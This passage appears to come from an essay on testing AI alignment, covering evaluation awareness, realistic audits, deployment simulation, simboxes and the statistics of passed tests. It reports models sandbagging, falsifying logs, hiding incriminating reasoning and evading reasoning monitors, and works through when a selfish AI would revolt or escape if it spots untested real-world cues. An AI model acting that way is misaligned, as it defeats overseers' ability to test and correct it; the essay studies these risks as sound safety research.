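Schoen and Nitishinskaya's results for o3 are also mixed. In a test where the model could falsify answers to a survey about its own wish for power, it reasoned more about oversight as training continued, but its rate of misconduct ended up near where it had started. In another test, the model learned that a high score on some questions would prevent its release. Between the end of capability training and the released version, metagaming in this test rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent of samples, and misconduct, here deliberately answering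 badly, rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. When the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would prevent release, metagaming no longer increased over the capability training, so the model thought about the test mainly when it had something to gain by it.

A third test gave o3 a goal and a chance to falsify a log. After safety training, misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent, and metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. The model may have learned to be honest, or to stop writing about the grader while still taking it into account. The researchers could not yet tell which, and were working on ways to find out.

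A drop in how often models mention being tested is also hard to interpret. The trade publication Forkast reported that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the new model might be less aware of the tests or might only be showing its awareness less.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did even better on some measures. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. Without the safeguards that surround them in real use, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in September 2026, did so in none. GPT-6 Astra may have come to respect limits, but a model that recognised the test and wanted to pass would produce the same result. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card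 that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that people should read the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it, which makes it harder to rule out that the model recognised the test.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. He also thought it safe to assume that, without a change of course,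 later versions would always be aware of tests. The trend supports his concern, but his prediction goes beyond the evidence, because developers can change the tests as well as the models.

An outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on a leading model's alignment because the model had talked too often about being in a test, according to a 2026 Anthropic document cited by Heidari and colleagues.

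A system might also behave well to pass its goals on to future models, if it realised that its actions during training would shape them. This would preserve bad goals as easily as good ones. An agent in a simbox that reasoned this way would have a motive to pass even if it expected to die with its world, because the developers keep the architectures that score well. Cannell's separation between testing a design and releasing an agent removes the agent's hope of escape, but an agent that has guessed what the testers are doing could still have this motive.

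### Making a test look real

Most developers have responded by trying to remove the cues. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods on audits made with Petri, a program in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays every person and computer that the tested model deals with. In the first method, critique refinement, the auditor drafts each move several times. A copy of the tested model criticises whatever looks artificial, the auditor revises the drafts, and the copy picks the one that looks most like real use. The second method, for programming tasks, runs the tested model inside software that real customers use, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so that the instructions and tools around it are genuine.

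To measure realism, the researchers showed a copy of the tested model one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the copy could not tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time. The table shows how often it picked the audit.

| Tested model | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Ordinary programming audit | Inside real programming software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
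| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Every figure improved but remained far from 50 percent, and in the last column only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Part of the gap comes from the subject matter, since people rarely ask a programming assistant to sabotage a competitor. To remove this difference, the researchers started some audits from the first message of a real programming session and compared each audit with the session it came from. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the best single method still won less than 20 percent of the time, so the simulated surroundings were also making the audits recognizable.

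More capable models were harder to fool. In an earlier version of the experiment, with a stronger auditor, the small model Haiku 4.5 judged ordinary audits more realistic than real conversations 66 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 percent for Opus 4.7. Critique refinement raised these figures to 83, 35 and 11 percent. It had a much larger effect on what the models wrote. Opus 4.7's rate of spoken awareness fell from 19 percent to less than 1 percent. Developers who measured only what the model wrote would have thought the problem was solved, but when asked, it could still pick out the audit about nine times in ten.

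This way of reducing the remarks at least doesn't teach the model to hide them, because the researchers changed the scenes and not the model. Training a model until it stopped mentioning tests would also reward it for suspecting a test and keeping quiet. However, the researchers' method gives a copy of the tested model some influence over the test. In principle, the copy could steer the auditor towards harmless scenes, though the researchers saw no sign of this.

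When critique refinement made the models less suspicious, the score for worrying behaviour rose for the two Claude models and Gemini but fell for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the difference to what happens in realistic scenes. In ordinary audits, the harm tends to be obvious, and Sonnet 4.6 refuses. In realistic ones, someone who seems to have authority asks for something harmful during routine work, and Sonnet often complies, even after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5's worst scores had come from dramatic acts that nobody had asked for, such as writing to a regulator when its managers told it to ignore documented wrongdoing, and the realistic scenes rarely provoked such acts. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026), cited in the paper, found that sabotage by Google's Gemini agents fell to nearly zero when the setting was more realistic and the instructions encouraged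 misbehaviour less.

Making a scene more realistic therefore changes the temptation as well as the suspicion, and comparing scores can't separate the two. Cannell's final test has this problem in an extreme form. It gives an agent power over everything, then makes it choose between its own life and everyone else's. The choice would reveal a lot about the agent's motives if the agent believed it was real, but the scene is about as unrealistic as a scene can be, so the test would have to rely on the agent's ignorance. An agent that has always lived in a magical valley has no other world to compare the scene with, unlike a language model, which knows about real offices.

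### Tests built from real usage

Developers can reuse real conversations instead of inventing test scenarios. In a method they call deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations that people had had with an older model, removed its last answer and had the new model answer instead. The earlier part of each conversation is real, so it contains few of the usual cues that suggest a test. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of the real ones. It also made unprompted remarks about alignment tests and metagaming at close to the same rates as in real use.

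The method is harder to apply to agents that run programs and change files, because what happens next depends on the state of other computers. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model act on live systems to see whether it does damage. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the computers' responses, and asked a third to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. At first the third model mistook the simulation for the real continuation only 11.6 percent of the time. They then gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a collection of past responses and permission to look things up without changing anything. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

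This is the best result so far for a simulated test, and it shows that a capable model can't always spot a test. But the model misses the test because the situations are ordinary. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. It also works only for situations that resemble past ones, and no model has had a real chance to take over the world in a past conversation. Developers can use these tests to learn how a model will treat its customers next month, but not what it would do with powers that no earlier model has had.

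*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a compromise. The researchers take a real session between a person and an AI agent and let an auditor continue it into a situation they want to test. They then measure how much less realistic the continuation is than the original session. Their comparison set of 30 real sessions includes ten in which an agent misbehaved, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't mark a transcript as a test. Continuations allow more serious temptations than pure replay does, but they have to depart further from the original as the stakes rise, and one that ended in world domination would lose whatever realism the first few messages had given it.

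### A system that can never be sure

All of these methods try to stop the system from suspecting a test. Some people have proposed relying on that suspicion instead. If an AI could never rule out that it was in a test, it might behave well everywhere. Millidge's planted opportunities already depend on something like this, since an AI that knows some opportunities are traps has a reason to avoid them all.

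In a version of the argument that circulated in 2026, a sensible civilisation would run many simulated trials before releasing a superintelligence. Most AIs that seem able to seize power would then be in trials, so an AI in that position should conclude that it probably is too. If it attacks in a simulation, its testers will shut it down. If it cooperates, it either passes the test or lives in the real world on good terms with people. An invitation from another AI to join a revolt wouldn't change this, because the invitation might be part of the trial.

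The reasoning resembles the effect of a belief in divine judgement, except that the AI also has to consider what it would gain if nobody is judging. Let *p* be the probability it gives to being in a test, *L* what it would lose by failing, and *G* what it would gain from a successful takeover of the real world. A selfish AI will behave well as long as

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*.

If *G* is nine times *L*, the AI behaves whenever *p*, the probability it assigns to being in a test, is above 90 percent. If it believes that a civilisation like ours runs 999 trials for each real release, *p* is 99.9 percent, so it has no reason to risk a revolt.

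The conclusion depends on what the AI thinks its testers want, and the argument assumes they want it to treat people well. But o3's confused guesses about graders show that a model can be sure it is being watched and still misjudge what the watcher wants. Testers might also be looking for ruthlessness or studying something unrelated to morals. Current models don't appear to believe they are being tested, at least in ordinary work. GPT-5.2 mistook only about one in twenty real conversations for a test, although nobody asked it whether the whole world might be simulated.

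If AI systems did come to suspect that they were being tested, they would behave more safely, but the tests would be less informative. Suppose one architecture produces kind agents and another produces selfish agents who are almost certain that somebody is testing them. Agents of both kinds give up their lives for the others in all 100 simulated worlds. Developers could correctly predict that both kinds will behave well as long as the suspicion lasts, but they could not tell which would still behave well if it ended. Publicising the tests to deter AI systems from misbehaving would make this worse, because it would give the selfish ones more reason to pretend.

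Cannell's plan can partly avoid the conflict, because the agents being tested are different from the system that people use. The agents in the simbox could remain unaware that they are being tested, so the judges would see what they are really like. The final system, which learns about our world from the start, would probably read about simboxes and might wonder whether it was in one. Its doubts could add a modest safeguard without affecting the earlier test results.

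The safeguard may not last, because an AI that gains power can investigate its world and may find evidence that the world is real. In the example above, the odds of a test start at 999 to 1, and the AI stops behaving well when they fall below 9 to 1. It would need to observe something more than 111 times as likely in the real world as in a simulation, which is not much evidence for a superintelligence to find. The comments under Cannell's 2022 post suggest one possible source. Testers must supply the computing power for any calculation whose answer the AI can check. If progress in computing eventually stalls, a superintelligence that demonstrably controlled all the computers on a planet could conclude that nobody would have enough computing power to simulate them.

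The Universal Alignment Test, a proposal from a small group of independent researchers, tries to meet this objection by changing what the AI wants. Its designers would make the AI care only about gaining influence in a world one level up, where its simulators would live, and be indifferent to any world that has no such level. In the formula, this sets *G* to zero, so the AI behaves well for any *p* above zero. It would try to impress its imagined simulators by treating the people in its own world the way the simulators would want an AI to treat them. Other readers objected that nobody should base safety on a superintelligence never finding out something true. The proposal's supporters answered that the AI could find out almost everything, as long as it never became absolutely certain.

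They did see that as civilisation spread through the galaxy, the AI would base its decisions on the tiny fraction of possible worlds large enough to simulate it all, and could form very strange ideas about what those simulators wanted. They hoped the AI would commit itself early, while the range of plausible simulators was still wide, perhaps by building a successor with humane values and then shutting itself down. A more immediate difficulty is that developers would have to give the AI exactly this unusual goal and no other. If training left it with even a slight interest in the world it actually lives in, *G* would no longer be zero, and its good behaviour would again depend on a doubt that weakens as it becomes more powerful.

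## What a run of passed tests proves

Suppose the agents in a simbox don't suspect they are being tested, so their behaviour is sincere. The team that built Ansa's valley keeps revising its design until it reaches Design F, whose victors all give up their lives for the others. Design F has passed every test so far, and the team wants to know how likely it is to fail the next one.

Surgeons faced the same question in the 1990s, when many took up keyhole surgery and some reported long series of operations without a death or complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a disaster absent from one series may still happen in the next, and gave a simple formula for how high the risk could be.

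### Three divided by the number of runs

Let *p* be the unknown chance that a run fails. A single run goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent runs all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were high, a clean record would be very surprising. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

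*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the short form, 3/*n*, for more than 30 cases.

After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 0.1 percent. A system with that failure rate and 1,000 separate chances to fail would fail at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

This is a worst case, since a system that never fails would produce the same 3,000 clean runs. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the rule's pessimism. A milder method starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then updates on the clean runs. The chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 occasions is then 1,000/4,001, or 25 percent.

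Nobody has a good reason to start from that assumption either. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) advise people to use everything they know about a risk, because cautious upper limits can backfire in later calculations. A team with a sound theory of why Design F makes agents kind could start from a low failure rate, and Yudkowsky would start from a very high one. The clean runs would bring their estimates closer together if both accepted the runs as relevant.

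A clean record, meaning a test run with no failures, is least useful for judging rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much such a record should change someone's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1 percent or 0.5 percent of prompts, and testers try 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench. A clean record is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower one, because the model would probably pass at either rate. For failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not double the odds in favour of the lower rate.

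Tests that provoke failure are much more informative. Kaur shows that if a procedure draws harmful behaviour from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, a single pass favours safety by 9 to 1, and two independent passes by 81 to 1. Cannell's choice between sacrifice and eternal rule might work like this, because a selfish agent has every reason to fail it. But the calculation needs the 90 percent figure, and a team can measure how often selfish designs fail only by testing designs it already knows are selfish.

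### What counts as one run

The formula assumes independent runs, so the team has to decide what counts as a run. Suppose it has tested Design F in 60 valleys with 30 learning agents each. If every agent counted as a run, *n* would be 1,800 and the bound would be 0.17 percent. But the agents in one valley are not independent, because they share a language and a religion and live through the same drought. If the first villagers happened to teach generosity, all 30 agents may have grown up generous for that reason.

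The team wants to know whether Design F would produce another good agent if it were trained again from scratch in a new place. The unit to count is therefore a whole training run in a separate world. The team has 60 of those, so the bound is 4.9 percent.

Testing one finished system is far easier. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing systems trained by reward and penalty, includes an example with a simulated walking robot. About 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show, at 90 percent confidence, that the failure rate is no more than 5 percent. Every episode tests the same trained controller, so the result does not show how a second controller trained with the same program would behave, which is what Cannell's plan depends on.

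Cannell's price for computing implies a cost of up to $300 million a valley, so 60 clean valleys would cost up to $18 billion. Getting the bound down to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 valleys and up to $900 billion. Cannell would save money by letting copies of an agent in a hundred worlds pool what they learn, but the hundred worlds would then train something close to one mind. They should count as roughly one run, so most of the saving comes from giving up the independence that the formula requires.

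Hidden connections between runs can mislead in the other direction too. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe a process in which a hidden factor, fixed at the start, decides whether every attempt will succeed. If the factor is present one time in ten, each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. The chance of two successes in a row is also 10 percent, not the 1 percent it would be if the attempts were independent. A trained AI resembles this process because all its copies share whatever character training gave them. Cannell plans only one final training run, so the 4.9 percent risk applies once and doesn't build up over 1,000 occasions as it did above. But if that run went wrong, the resulting system might betray people at every good opportunity.

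Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show that test results support a much weaker safety claim if an AI keeps its progress after a failed attempt. They consider a dangerous task with four stages, such as an AI setting up computers of its own. Evaluators start the AI at the beginning of each stage ten times, and it fails all forty attempts. If the AI has to restart the whole task after every failure in real use, evaluators can claim with 97.5 percent confidence that it has at most a 1 percent chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If it keeps the stages it has completed, they can claim this for only 10 attempts. An AI trying to escape would probably keep some of its progress, such as a stolen password.

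The main attraction of a simbox is the freedom to try again, but repeated tries also make a lucky pass more likely. A design that fails in 5 percent of worlds has a 4.6 percent chance of getting through 60 worlds without a failure. If the team tries twenty such designs, the chance that at least one gets a clean record by luck is 61 percent. The team can easily correct for this by requiring 117 clean worlds from each design, which brings the chance of any lucky pass among the twenty back below 5 percent. It can drop a design at its first failure, but it has to count every design it tried, including those that failed.

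### The distance between two settings

So far the arithmetic covers only further runs in the same kind of simulation. To reach the real world, the team needs a measure of how much the two settings differ. Statisticians often use the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities of the same event in the two settings:

*d* = the largest value, over all events *A*, of |S(*A*) − R(*A*)|.

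S(*A*) is the probability of event *A* in the simulation, and R(*A*) is its probability in reality. An event can be anything that a complete record of a run might show. If 10 percent of simulated agents live through a famine and 4 percent of real systems do, the distance *d* is at least 0.06. The distance is 0 when the simulation and reality are statistically identical and 1 when no record could come from both.

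"The system fails" is one of these events, so its probability cannot differ between the settings by more than *d*:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + *d*.

Nobody can list every possible event and compare the probabilities, but a detector gives a lower limit on *d*. Toss a coin, show the detector a record from the simulation or from reality depending on the result, and ask which it is. Let *A* be the set of records that it labels as simulated. Its accuracy is

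*a* = ½ S(*A*) + ½ (1 − R(*A*)) = ½ + ½ (S(*A*) − R(*A*)).

The difference in the last bracket is at most *d*, so *d* is at least 2*a* − 1. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that the best possible detector is wrong exactly (1 − *d*)/2 of the time, so for that detector 2*a* − 1 equals *d*.

If a detector is right 70 percent of the time, *d* is at least 0.4. Even if the system never failed in simulation, the formula would allow it to fail in 40 percent of real cases or more, so it gives no useful guarantee. Current models recognise many ordinary tests with far more than 70 percent accuracy. Longer records are also easier to tell apart, so *d* will be at least as large for a simulated lifetime as for a simulated conversation.

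A large *d* doesn't show that the system is dangerous, because the formula counts every difference, including ones that have no effect on behaviour. A simulated valley with two moons would be easy to distinguish from Earth, but the second moon probably wouldn't change whether an agent is kind. Srivastava mentions a related bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which replaces *d* with a narrower measure tied to a chosen class of models. To use a narrower measure here, the team would have to know which differences are safe to ignore.

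### A detector that does no better than chance

Even a very realistic simulation may not solve the problem, because a detector's accuracy gives only a lower limit on *d*. In OpenAI's best attempt at simulating other computers, the detector did no better than chance. But a better detector might notice a difference that this one missed, and even a tiny difference can be enough for a disaster.

Imagine a system that behaves well unless it finds a connection to the outside world that nobody is monitoring. This happens in 1 of every 1,000 real cases and never in the simulation. The system will pass 3,000 tests, or 3 million. Over 10,000 real cases, the chance that it meets the cue at least once, and fails, is

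1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 99.995 percent.

This doesn't contradict the formula. If the cue is the only difference, *d* is 0.001 for a single case, and the system fails in 0.1 percent of real cases, which is the most the formula allows. The small risk adds up over 10,000 cases.

A perfect detector would classify single cases correctly 50.05 percent of the time. To distinguish that from guessing with reasonable confidence, the team would need about four million comparisons, with enough real cases among them for the cue to appear. The team could collect those for a chatbot, but it can't collect four million cases in which a superintelligence had a real chance to take over.

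This kind of failure can happen without deceit. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose makers tested it on data with very little snow, and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. Testers would eventually discover the problem if snow appeared in some of their tests. When a cue appears in a fraction ε of tests, they need about ln(1/η)/ε tests to see it at least once with probability 1 − η. If snow appears in one test in 100,000, they need about 300,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

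When the cue is a sign of testing itself, more tests of the same kind don't help. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if a system's behaviour can depend on such signs, passed tests identify only a class of systems that behave alike under test. That class may include both systems that are well aligned and systems that aren't. Santos-Grueiro built a demonstration by giving a small version of Meta's Llama model some ordinary training on examples. The model then complied perfectly when the text openly signalled an evaluation, but less reliably when the text only implied one. The paper still treats passing as necessary evidence of alignment, since a system that fails has shown a real fault.

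The judges in a simbox can examine an agent's thoughts as well as its behaviour. They might find an agent wondering what it would do if it ever got hold of an unguarded source of magic, and lower its score before it found one. But an agent may not think about a temptation until it meets one, and until then its thoughts will show no more sign of a problem than its behaviour does.

### Sampling whole worlds

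Testing in many different worlds makes a surprise less likely. In a short talk, *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Adam Kalai (2025) proposed doing this systematically. Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, based the idea loosely on a 2021 paper from his time at Microsoft Research. He suggested that researchers evaluate the process that produces a model, which he compared to the model's DNA. This process is a program that people write, and running it on training data produces a trained and, hopefully, aligned model.

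Researchers would first build many simulated environments, each with its own artificial training data and simulated people. For each environment they would write a small program that checks whether the AI has failed, which might mean that it took control or that somebody used it to kill everyone. They would then run the whole training process from scratch in every environment, release the resulting model there and let events play out to the end, which they can't safely do in reality. Kalai pointed out that this gives a precise meaning to a principle like "don't kill everyone", because the environment and its failure program define what counts as breaking it.

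The proposal resembles Cannell's, with a program in place of the human judges. Each environment counts as one run, because it contributes one complete training process and one result. If researchers pick 3,000 environments at random from some distribution and the process never fails, then by the earlier formula, at 95 percent confidence, it would fail in at most 0.1 percent of further environments from the same distribution.

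Kalai acknowledged that the result extends to our world only if our world could plausibly have come from that distribution. He still preferred a broad range of simulations to a single careful imitation of reality, because researchers who get the one imitation wrong have no guarantee. As an analogy, he said that someone who wants to know whether a treatment will work on them could try it on many other people, or even on animals.

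A little arithmetic shows what breadth can achieve. Suppose that only 1 percent of the possible environments resemble ours in the ways that matter. Even if all the failures happened in those environments, the failure rate there could not exceed

0.1 percent ÷ 1 percent = 10 percent.

The guarantee is now a hundred times weaker, but it still sets some limit. If no environment resembles ours, the formula divides by zero and the tests set no limit on what will happen here. The earlier formula sets no limit in that case either, because *d* could be as high as 1. Using more varied environments makes it more likely that some resemble ours, but leaves fewer of each kind. Nobody knows which resemblances matter, so nobody can say what percentage of the environments resemble ours in the ways that do.

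Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the reference class problem. A case belongs to many groups, each with its own failure rate, and it is unclear which rate applies to it. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who predict many cases at once. But Kalai needs to predict one case, because there is only one real world.

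He called the idea a research direction and said no paper on it existed yet. Running a full training process thousands of times would be very expensive, and researchers could make the simulators too strict or too simple. They would also have to persuade developers to use the simulators.

### Whether any guarantee survives

Yudkowsky rejects statistical guarantees of this kind. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he uses the example of Mars Observer, a NASA probe that went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test a probe in a vacuum chamber or a centrifuge, but it could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground. Yudkowsky concludes that a difference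 between training and use "takes all mathematical guarantees and throws them out the window".

Arbital's *Context disaster*, an earlier account of the same view, compares the two settings to barrels. Random draws from one barrel support a guarantee only about further draws from that barrel.

This is mathematically correct. The formulas above cover a different setting only if we have a limit on *d*, or on how rare worlds like ours are, and the tests don't provide one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption, that an AI's chances of success are no higher in real use than in the audit. They call this the transport assumption and note that the audit does not test it.

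The tests still have some value without the guarantee. Arbital accepts that draws from one barrel can be evidence about another if the two are similar. Medicine relies on this all the time, since the patients who take a drug next year are not a random sample from the population in the trial. Kaur points out that after disasters such as thalidomide, regulators demanded larger and better-planned trials. They also learned to trust an indirect measure, such as a blood test, only if it predicts the outcome that matters in the patients who will receive the drug. A commenter under *Irretrievability* drew a related point from forecasting research, that even seemingly unique events usually have something in common with earlier ones.

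The best reply to Yudkowsky builds on Kalai's use of many worlds. Moving from a fishing village to an empire is a distribution shift. A team could develop its design in some kinds of world and test it in kinds the team had never used. If Design F still produced good rulers after thousands of such moves, it would be harder to believe that it worked only in the conditions its makers had in mind. The team would have evidence about how the design copes with unfamiliar conditions in general, which NASA could not get by testing one probe in one chamber.

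Yudkowsky writes of safe experiments that "the distribution is inherently different not least because it is safe". All 3,000 worlds are safe, however much they vary otherwise, and a clever AI might take that into account.

His ten-dollar loan raised the same objection, and a simbox is designed to meet it by keeping the agents unaware that the test is safe. Arbital imagines guarding against con men in business by choosing partners only from people who have worn a thought recorder since birth, so that anyone could look up their first idea about fooling the recorder. The judges in a simbox would have nearly the same record of the agents' thoughts, if they could read it.

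But the simulated worlds would also all be designed by people, be small enough to run on the team's computers, and lack the modern knowledge that the final system will learn from the start. If Design F fails only in a mind with that knowledge, it will pass in every simulated world. Running 30,000 worlds instead of 3,000 would make the statistical bound ten times tighter, but that failure would be no easier to find.

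## The step from the simulation to the real world

At some point the team behind Design F has to move beyond its simulated valleys and train a system on data about our world. The new system will learn about computers, companies, weapons and the people who made it. If it also becomes able to take over, the team is making its first critical try, no matter how many simulated tries it made before.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argues that "there just isn’t a nonlethal way to test out lethal levels of superintelligence". He is replying to a claim he has often heard, that developers can test in advance. His example is the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA approved in 1984, launched in 1992 and lost to a suspected valve leak, after spending $813 million on the mission. The engineers had experience from earlier probes, could test parts on the ground,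 and knew the relevant laws of physics almost exactly. These advantages helped, and the probe almost reached its orbit. Yudkowsky argues that developers understand the inside of an AI system far less well than NASA understood space, and that going from harmless AI to superintelligence changes more than going from a test chamber to a real flight.

One lost probe doesn't show how often first attempts fail. NASA's first two attempts to land on Mars, in 1976, both succeeded. Yudkowsky accepts that space engineers succeed more often than not, and thinks this is partly because they choose feasible projects, starting from a plan that should work according to known science. They would refuse to build a contagious virus that stops ageing, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would look like. By this standard, a team that can explain why Design F makes agents kind is in a position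 similar to the space engineers', while a team that adjusted the settings until the scores improved is closer to trying to build the virus.

A simbox does let testers see, without risking their own lives, how an AI acts when it has the opportunity to kill. Ansa had the power of life and death over everyone she knew, and the testers came to no harm. But she had no power over the testers and knew nothing about their world.

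In an exchange with Buck Shlegeris, Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical example. Suppose two dozen things change when AI becomes able to kill everyone. Developers notice earlier, harmless versions of twelve, and they foresee six more and provoke them on purpose. The last six are surprises. If two-thirds of the developers' solutions survive the surprises and one-third fail, he wrote, everyone is dead. Shlegeris replied that saying a safety method must work in conditions where nobody can test it isn't a strong argument on its own, and that critics have to say what is different about those conditions. He also saw no reason to expect two dozen changes, because machine learning doesn't normally make so many big jumps.

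Another participant objected that Yudkowsky's count assumes every solution has to work. Suppose a team has three safeguards, each with an independent two-in-three chance of surviving. Then

chance that all three survive = (2/3)³ = 30 percent,

chance that at least one survives = 1 − (1/3)³ = 96 percent.

The second figure applies if any one safeguard is enough to prevent a catastrophe. It is too optimistic for AI because the safeguards aren't independent. If the system's own character fails, a powerful and hostile mind will try to defeat the other two. A simbox is meant to improve the system's character, so much depends on whether its results carry over to the real world.

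### Running the same code

In a 2023 discussion of the first critical try, a critic told Cannell that the problem lies mostly in implementation, because even if simulated tests revealed a perfect design, developers would still have to build it correctly the first time. Cannell replied that anyone with a perfect solution would be mostly done, since implementing it would largely mean running exactly the same code in the real world. He set aside the question of whose values the system should serve.

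Software has an advantage over space probes, because a programmer can copy a program exactly, while NASA built each probe specially for its mission. But Cannell's answer relies on the word "perfect", and in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* he calls perfect alignment "a fool’s errand" and aims only to match the most altruistic humans. The developers would also have to change some of the code for the real world.

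Simulated agents have senses that suit their own world, while the real system will take in web pages, video and computer files. This difference also causes a problem for Cannell's shortcut of building circuits from early agents into later ones. A circuit from the valley will have learned to recognise the joys and troubles of simulated villagers. The developers must either hope that it also recognises those of real people, or make a new circuit from agents trained on real data. The simulated tests will not have covered that new circuit.

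It's also hard to decide when concern for others should take over from self-interest in a real system. In Design B, this happened at the age of twelve. But Cannell estimates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took in the equivalent of 5,000 years of human experience in a few months, so it's not obvious what point in such a system's development corresponds to age twelve. Developers could measure its age by the amount of data or by its ability, and if they choose badly, they may get a powerful system that is still selfish.

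Developers can stop the run if they catch the mistake while the system is weak. But Cannell's agents are supposed to be selfish when young, so a faulty system and a sound one would look the same at first.

The critic is right that the last run can be a critical try, and that a sound design doesn't guarantee a sound result. This makes simulated testing less valuable, but still useful, because a team can practise converting a design from one world to another. It could develop the design in worlds with one kind of sense and one pace of learning, move it to worlds with different ones, and count any mistakes in the move as failures of the design. By the time of the real run, the team would have made hundreds of such moves, though none to a world as unfamiliar to the design as ours.

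### The same seed in different soil

The critic who had asked Cannell about animatronic robots strongly favoured testing AI in sandboxes before release. He still worried that the same starting code might grow into a well-behaved AI in the sandbox and a dangerous one in the real world. The developers could copy every line correctly and still get a different mind, so this problem is distinct from a programming mistake.

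Cannell agreed that this was a problem of distribution shift and proposed to solve it by varying the tests, from small trials of empathy to whole simulated takeovers. He thought this might be easier than many scientific simulations, since the physics doesn't have to match ours. The critic asked whether the simulation would contain real humans, since leaving them out seemed like a big difference. Cannell said it might include them at first but wouldn't need to. His agents would learn to serve the values of whatever other agents they met, and once released they would treat humans as one more kind of agent. He expected the result to be safe by the standard of bringing new humans into the world.

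It is easier to believe that intelligence will carry over from the simulation to the real world than that altruism will. An agent with false beliefs about its surroundings makes bad predictions, runs into trouble and learns better, but an agent that cares about the wrong things may never run into trouble, so nothing forces it to change. A general learner placed in a new world will probably come to understand it, but it could understand the people there very well without caring about them.

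Cannell's own post contains some of the best evidence against him. It describes how brain regions that normally handle vision can develop into a sonar system in people who cannot see, so the same design produces a very different adult brain when its input differs. He writes that an architecture's constraints on a mind are not fixed or permanent, and he expects future minds to differ mainly because of the worlds they grow up in. He also notes that two roughly similar networks tend to learn the same features from pictures of the real world. But those networks learn from the same kind of data, and the final run in his plan would use different data.

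Cannell's account of how altruism develops raises the same concern. In it, a crude inborn detector has to find the right part of the learned mind during a limited period of childhood. He says this can fail if early life differs too much from what evolution prepared the brain for. For example, a newly hatched gosling takes the first large moving thing it sees for its mother, so it can imprint on a scientist. Siblings who grew up apart can be attracted to each other, because the brain seems to identify close relatives by their presence in childhood, and without that the usual aversion doesn't develop. A system trained on text and video might similarly come to care about the wrong people, such as those in its training data or whoever writes in the most distressed tone.

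### Two thousand years of empathy

Cannell's main evidence that altruism carries over is that human love and empathy have survived 2,000 years of changing surroundings while the genome has stayed almost the same. He described this as a lower bound that a designed architecture could improve on.

The example does show that concern for others can survive an enormous change in what people know. A child who learns about computers and nuclear weapons doesn't usually stop loving her sister. This is evidence against the idea that any new knowledge is likely to make an altruistic mind stop being altruistic.

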